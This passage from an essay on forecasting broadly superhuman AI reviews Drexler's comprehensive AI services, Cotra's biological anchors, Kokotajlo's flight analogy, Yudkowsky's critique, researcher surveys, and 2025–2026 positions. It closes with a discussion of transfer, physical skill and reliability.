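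Such a chip is hard to classify as narrow or general. The hardware is narrow, since it runs only one model, but that model can answer questions on almost any subject. Here the general ability came first, and engineers then specialised the hardware to make it cheaper and faster.

A newer general model soon overtook OpenAI's programming specialist, much as Intel's chips once overtook custom ones. If this comparison holds, specialist AI models would return if general models improved more slowly, because each specialist's lead would last longer. Their return therefore wouldn't show that the general approach had failed.

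### Specialists before people

Evolution also seems to have produced narrow feats before general competence. LaBarbera notes that chimpanzees strip twigs to catch termites, beavers arrange logs into dams, and some worms and insect larvae glue sand grains into homes, but calls each of these species "a one-trick pony" compared with human toolmakers. Bats were hunting by echo more than 50 million years ago, while our species is about 300,000 years old.

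The parallel with machines is loose, however. A beaver also finds food, escapes from wolves, raises young and repairs its dam after a flood. It was never as narrow as a locomotive, because an animal that could do only one thing would soon die. If a rat counts as generally competent, then evolution produced general competence very early, before many of its most impressive specialists, though the human range of tools and reasoning came late.

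Hindsight weakens even that evidence. Only a species with unusually broad abilities will write a history of abilities, and it will find that earlier species were narrower. Humans are also the only such species, so nobody can tell whether narrow abilities were likely to come first or did so by accident.

If the case is evidence at all, it suggests a long wait followed by a fast change. The human line split from the chimpanzee line about 6 or 7 million years ago, and animals with nervous systems have existed for nearly 100 times as long. Language may have been a shared method, since it let people learn skills that others had discovered instead of waiting for those skills to evolve.

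## Forecasts of broadly superhuman AI drawn from the record

Since 2019, forecasters have tried to predict advanced AI from the way engineers build software, the computation in a brain and the history of flight. Others have asked AI researchers when they expect it. By late 2026, enough had happened to check parts of each forecast. But the forecasts don't all predict the same thing, and some are about AI less capable than broadly superhuman AI.

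### Drexler's services, 2019

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubted that general ability had to come from one general machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described general ability as a growing collection of specialised services, such as translation, image recognition and engineering design. One of these services develops new ones. When somebody needs something that no existing service provides, this service interprets the request, builds a system, tests it and monitors it in use. Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services. He wrote in his January 2019 slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, that "comprehensive" has the same role in this term as "general" has in AGI.

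Drexler argued that AI research is a set of human tasks, so if AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can automate AI research too. AI development would then speed up without any single program rewriting itself. The resulting products can stay narrow. A translation system might need to know a great deal of history and chemistry, but it would not need to do anything except translate. Drexler therefore expected high-level services to arrive before general agents, and he saw little value in building such agents at all. He gave no date for general competence, but expected it once machines could work fast enough at building the specialized systems that were still missing.

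The part about specialists has held up poorly. A single general model now translates, writes programs and proves theorems, and OpenAI's o3 beat a system the company had built specially for a programming contest. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had imagined specialised systems would provide specialised services, and that language models weakened but did not refute his argument that one general system would be too complex.

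Drexler's account of AI development has held up better. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model for which earlier models played a major role in supervising the training. Companies also still specialise general models before using them, as Figure did when it adapted Helix separately to each household chore. But a development service needs quick, cheap tests, which are easier to run for office work than for housework, so Drexler's route to general competence is much faster for office work.

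### Cotra's biological anchors, 2020

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to turn the brain's computation into a date. She asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method had five steps:

1. Estimate how much the brain computes. Her middle figure was $10^{15}$ operations a second.
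2. Convert this into what an AI model would need. Paul Christiano's estimates of the gap between artefacts and organs suggested a large penalty for human engineering. Cotra weighed them against other considerations, such as the many survival skills that an AI model could do without, and settled on a factor of ten, or $10^{16}$ operations a second.
3. Estimate the computation needed to train such a model with the methods of 2020.
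4. Reduce that figure each year as algorithms improve. She assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three years.
5. Find when a developer could pay for it, given falling computer prices and rising budgets.

The third step is the least certain. The training computation is roughly

$$C = F \times H \times D$$

where $F$ is the $10^{16}$ operations that the model performs per second of experience and $D$ is the number of rounds of feedback it needs, about $10^{13}$ if trends from smaller models continue. $H$ is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience before anyone can tell whether the model did well. It might be a second for predicting a word and years for running a company. The formula gives $10^{29} \times H$, and Cotra's own estimates centred on about ten times that.

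With a horizon of one hour, her figure is about $4 \times 10^{33}$ operations, some 40 billion times what GPT-3 needed. *Biological Anchors* puts the 2020 price at about a dollar per $10^{17}$ operations, so the training would have cost around 40 quadrillion dollars, far more than all the money in the world.

Since nobody knew the right horizon, Cotra used three ranges and added three other ways of counting. Epoch AI gives the middle estimate for each.

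| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within minutes | $10^{32}$ | 20% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after minutes to days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after weeks to decades | $10^{37}$ | 15% |
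| Evolution | All computation by animals with neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The weights follow *Biological Anchors*; Epoch AI swaps the short- and long-horizon weights. The first row starts from a brain that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second for about a billion seconds, or $10^{24}$ in all. Cotra increased this total partly because human devices are usually less efficient than natural ones.

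The evolution anchor multiplies $10^{16}$ seconds by $10^{21}$ animals by $10^4$ operations a second, which treats the average animal as a tiny worm. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects objections to it. One is that the anchor leaves out the environment in which the animals evolved, and a critic who included a simulation of the Earth down to its molecules got $10^{60}$ operations. Ahuja and Schmidt's own estimate, about $2 \times 10^{40}$, starts from the sunlight that reaches the Earth and assumes that life turns energy into computation as efficiently as a human body does. These estimates span 20 orders of magnitude, but raising the anchor barely changes the forecast's median because the anchor had little weight and was already very high.

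Cotra's model gave an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. Its median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

Scott Alexander, the author of *Biological Anchors*, returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra had expected effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold. If developers had about 12 orders of magnitude to cross from 2020 and growth is $g$-fold a year, the crossing takes

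$$t = \frac{12}{\log_{10} g}$$

years. That is about 22 years at Cotra's rate and 12 at the actual one, which would move the date from 2042 to 2032. (Cotra's own median was later, partly because she expected growth to slow.) When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into a successor to Cotra's model, it gave 2030.

Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra assumed they would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200 per cent. She had relied mainly on a single study of image classifiers, and said she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

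The gap between artefacts and organs affected the forecast date much less than the attention it received would suggest. If Cotra had used Christiano's upper figure of 1,000 instead of her factor of ten, the compute requirement would have risen a hundredfold, which developers cover in about two years at the measured rate. A forecaster who wants a more accurate date should therefore study the rate of progress before refining the comparison with biology.

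Alexander also notes that the original model gave less than a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. The corrected date of about 2030 has not yet been tested, and it depends on the original model's assumption that enough computation will produce transformative AI.

### Kokotajlo's flight argument, 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2021 that the brain's complexity is little evidence that AI is hard to build. He asked readers to imagine a sceptic who, before the first aeroplanes, listed everything birds could do that nobody could copy, such as flapping, regrowing feathers, correcting for tiny eddies in the air and soaring for hours without a wingbeat. The list would have been accurate, but it would have been poor evidence that aeroplanes were hard to build, because the first ones needed very few of these abilities.

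Kokotajlo argues that natural selection keeps refining a design long after a simple one would have worked, so its products end up complicated and efficient whether or not the problem requires it. Even if a simple artificial network ten times the size of a brain could do everything a brain does, the brain would still look as it does now. So a sceptic who names something that brains do and AI can't, such as learning from few examples, also has to show that AI needs this ability and that researchers won't find a way to provide it soon.

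Kokotajlo proposed that the power-to-weight ratio of engines determined when powered flight arrived. He guessed that aeroplanes had appeared soon after engines matched bird muscle on this measure, and figures his assistant collected afterwards supported the guess. Extra power also made design easier, since a clumsier aircraft could still fly. For AI, he proposed network size and training length as the corresponding measures. His milestone was a network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. He thought it plausible that human-level AI would follow within a few years, though he called flight only weak evidence for this.

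Cotra's unadjusted lifetime figure puts the milestone at $10^{24}$ operations. Google's language model PaLM passed it in 2022, using about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ according to Epoch AI. PaLM was still far smaller than a brain, so it passed the milestone only in total computation. Four years later, general models were proving famous conjectures, much as Kokotajlo's argument would predict, but they could barely put a plate in a dishwasher. The date is also uncertain because estimates of the brain's computation run from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second. Depending on the estimate, models could have passed the milestone anywhere from before GPT-3 to about 2025.

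The usual objection is that Kokotajlo picked one case. He guessed about engines before he saw the data, but he did not choose flight at random from the history of technology. One reader offered nuclear fusion as a counterexample. Fusion works in stars and physicists know the key variables, yet no fusion power station exists. Another reader pointed out that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved once.

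Legged robots are a closer counterexample. By 2024, electric motors had ten times the specific power of muscle, but robots still ran slower than people. Applying Kokotajlo's method to running, with specific power as the variable, would have given a date that was much too early. Samuel Langley's failure showed that power was not sufficient even for flight, and Kokotajlo later admitted that his example of a crude but overpowered aircraft would have been unstable.

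He asked for a wider study of machines that have a counterpart in nature, which AI Impacts had planned to do with its list of 32 problems. Without such a study, his argument weakens a common reason for expecting a long wait for superhuman AI, but it is less useful for predicting a date.

### Yudkowsky's critique, 2021

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, thought that no comparison with biology could give a date. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he wrote that the timing depends on the hardware available, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much hardware a given level of knowledge requires. In symbols, human-level AI becomes possible once

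$$A(t) \ge R\big(K(t)\big)$$

where $A$ is the available hardware, $K$ is knowledge and $R$ is the hardware that this knowledge requires. Forecasters can plot $A$. They have no good measure of $K$ and know almost nothing about $R$.

Yudkowsky's main evidence was the failure of a 1988 forecast by Hans Moravec, who estimated that the brain performs $10^{13}$ operations a second and expected human-level AI when supercomputers matched that speed, in about 2010. Supercomputers reached it two years early, but human-level AI did not follow. Later forecasters instead estimated the computation used by evolution, and Cotra estimated the computation needed for training runs. Each corrected the previous estimate but kept the assumption that brains and computers use computation in comparable ways. Yudkowsky pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, and that nobody would predict human-level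 AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts.

He also cited a half-serious rule from the writer Charles Platt, that forecasts always put human-level AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2050 fits the rule exactly. Yudkowsky thought such estimates would tend to be too late, because researchers keep looking for methods that need less computing power than the one a forecaster has assumed.

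Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's estimate was closer to an upper limit on the date than a prediction, because by the time somebody can afford the expensive route, somebody will probably have taken it or a cheaper one. He thought that past forecasts fitted Platt's rule only loosely, and his own median was 40 years away. He also defended Moravec, arguing that an error of three orders of magnitude would have moved Moravec's date only to 2020, and that a range of 2010 to 2020 was impressive compared with the common assumption that nothing of the kind was coming. Progress since then has strengthened this defence.

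Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was probably too late, and her largest error was in the growth of knowledge, the factor he had said nobody could plot. But he was wrong about how AI would advance. He suspected that larger versions of GPT-3 would stop improving before long and expected new methods to replace them. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, progress has mostly followed the measured trends instead. He mentioned mixture of experts, in which only part of a network works on each input, as an idea that could cut costs but that he did not expect to go far, and many leading models now use it.

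His strongest claim, that the whole calculation was worthless, is hard to defend. Changing one number in Cotra's model would have brought its prediction close to the dates forecasters discuss today. That number was hard to measure well in 2020, but researchers have since measured it.

### What researchers expected

Surveys are a check on all these arguments because most AI researchers were not using them. In 2016 Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, and colleagues asked 352 researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. *Biological Anchors* reports that the median answer was 2062. The survey also asked about 32 specific tasks, and several of those forecasts can now be checked.

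Researchers expected laundry to be the third task machines could do, slightly after winning at the video game Angry Birds and at the World Series of Poker. They expected it before every other physical task and long before advanced mathematics.

| Task | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop worker | About 2022 | Not shown by late 2026 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | About 2028 | Arguably April 2026 |
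| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals without help | About 2060 | 2026, with some human guidance |

Nobody has held the exact race that Grace and colleagues described. But in Beijing, the humanoid Lightning ran a half-marathon at an average pace that would cover 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes, and no person has run that distance in less than twelve and a half. The robot had a dedicated course and needed help after a fall, so the result might not count under a strict reading of the forecast. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition paper, on which the best student scored 90.

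Researchers had expected machines to do laundry about 38 years before they could do research mathematics, but laundry will now come later. By 2026, Helix could fold towels in strangers' homes, but not as reliably as a shop worker's job requires.

The 2,778 researchers in a larger 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues made the same mistake. The median researcher expected a robot to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, and AI to solve a famous mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 27. AI solved two of the seven, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, within three years, while GPT-6 Astra still had trouble pushing a plug into a socket. In late 2025, the median estimate from a Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts was a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040, but this happened about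 a year later.

Forecasts in the 2023 survey also depended heavily on the wording of the question. Researchers gave a median date of 2047 for when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for when machines could fully take over every occupation. An occupation is a set of tasks, and both questions excluded whether anyone would adopt the machines, so the second date should be no later than the first. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned researchers to one question or the other, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the 69-year gap.

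One possible reason is that the question about occupations first asked about particular jobs. This may have led researchers to think about the last job to be automated, such as a surgeon's, while "every task" sounds like a general level of ability. As in the calculation with 20 skills, the last skill can arrive long after the typical one. If so, 2116 is closer to what researchers expect when they picture the hardest cases. Neither date is very reliable, though, because researchers have been decades too pessimistic about mathematics and too optimistic about housework.

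### Positions in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and said that the model likely marked the onset of AGI. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Astra was a clear advance over its predecessor on tasks from OSWorld 2.0, the test of using ordinary computer programs. Franzen reports that it scored about seven percentage points higher and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. But none of the published tests directly measures whether Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

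Franzen is also cautious about Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3, because the software around a model affects the result so much. A month earlier, the chipmaker Nvidia had used such software to get a perfect score on the test's public games.

Kokotajlo expects broadly superhuman AI soon, but he has moved his dates both later and earlier. In April 2025 he and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. His own median at the time was 2028, and by November it was around 2030. In spring 2026 he moved his date for AI that can do all the programming at a leading company from late 2029 to mid-2028. These changes are reasonable responses to new evidence, but they also show how much a few months of results can change such forecasts.

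Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to reorganise their work around those products. Factories took about 40 years to make good use of electric motors. The number of working horses in England kept growing for 72 years after the Rainhill trials, which also fits their argument. But the essay is mainly about AI's effects, and AI could become broadly superhuman long before most companies reorganise around it.

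Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company, argues that language models learn from the wrong material. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly two megabytes a second through the eyes:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^6 \approx 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that AI needs to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data. The comparison is rough, because much of what reaches the eye is repetitive. In 2024 he thought that even his own approach might take ten years to reach human level, so he disagrees with OpenAI more about how to build human-level AI than about whether it will arrive this century.

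Rodney Brooks gives the latest dates. In 2018 he predicted that no AI system would be as capable as a mouse before 2030, and that no robot would seem as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. In January 2026 he added that robot hands in practical use would remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036. None of these dates has passed, and the mathematics results don't bear on his predictions, because the abilities he describes don't include mathematics.

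### Transfer, physical skill and reliability

Part of the disagreement is about transfer, meaning whether skill at some tasks will keep improving performance at others. If it does, the remaining skills may arrive close together. The best evidence for transfer is that Astra could control a robot arm although OpenAI had not presented it as a robotics model, and that broad recordings of human behaviour raised Helix's success rate sixfold. LeCun would expect training on text to help much less with physical tasks. The models of November 2026 are a poor test of his view because companies may have trained them specifically for robots. A general model that became good at housework without such training would be strong evidence against it.

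The forecasters also differ on whether physical skill counts. "Every task" in the surveys includes plumbing. OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" might not, depending on how one values such work. Kokotajlo's scenario needs AI that can do AI research, which happens largely on computers, and that AI then designs better robots. So OpenAI could be right about office work in the same year that Brooks is right about manual skill. Brooks's objection matters a great deal for broadly superhuman AI because so many kinds of task involve handling things.

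Reliability may lag ability. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues reported in early 2026 that, across 14 models, successive releases had become much more capable but only slightly more reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* later found a smaller gap between the best models' accuracy on one try and their consistency over repeated tries.

LeCun has argued that long answers are bound to fail because errors compound from word to word, as they did from step to step for the robot hand with the Rubik's cube. With one fatal error per thousand words, a thousand-word answer would succeed 37 per cent of the time, and a proof of 17 million lines would be impossible. Claude was able to prove the Riemann hypothesis because a computer checked every step, which let the model find and correct its mistakes. A robot working in a kitchen has no such checker, and it can't undo some mistakes, such as breaking a glass.

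Driving shows how long it can take to make a machine reliable in the physical world. In 1987 a van built by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns drove itself along an empty stretch of motorway at more than 90 kilometres an hour. The American company Waymo did not open a taxi service without safety drivers to the general public until 2020. Engineers needed most of those 33 years to handle the rare events that a motorway demonstration leaves out. They also had to wait for neural networks that could recognise objects in camera images, which developers starting on household robots today already have.
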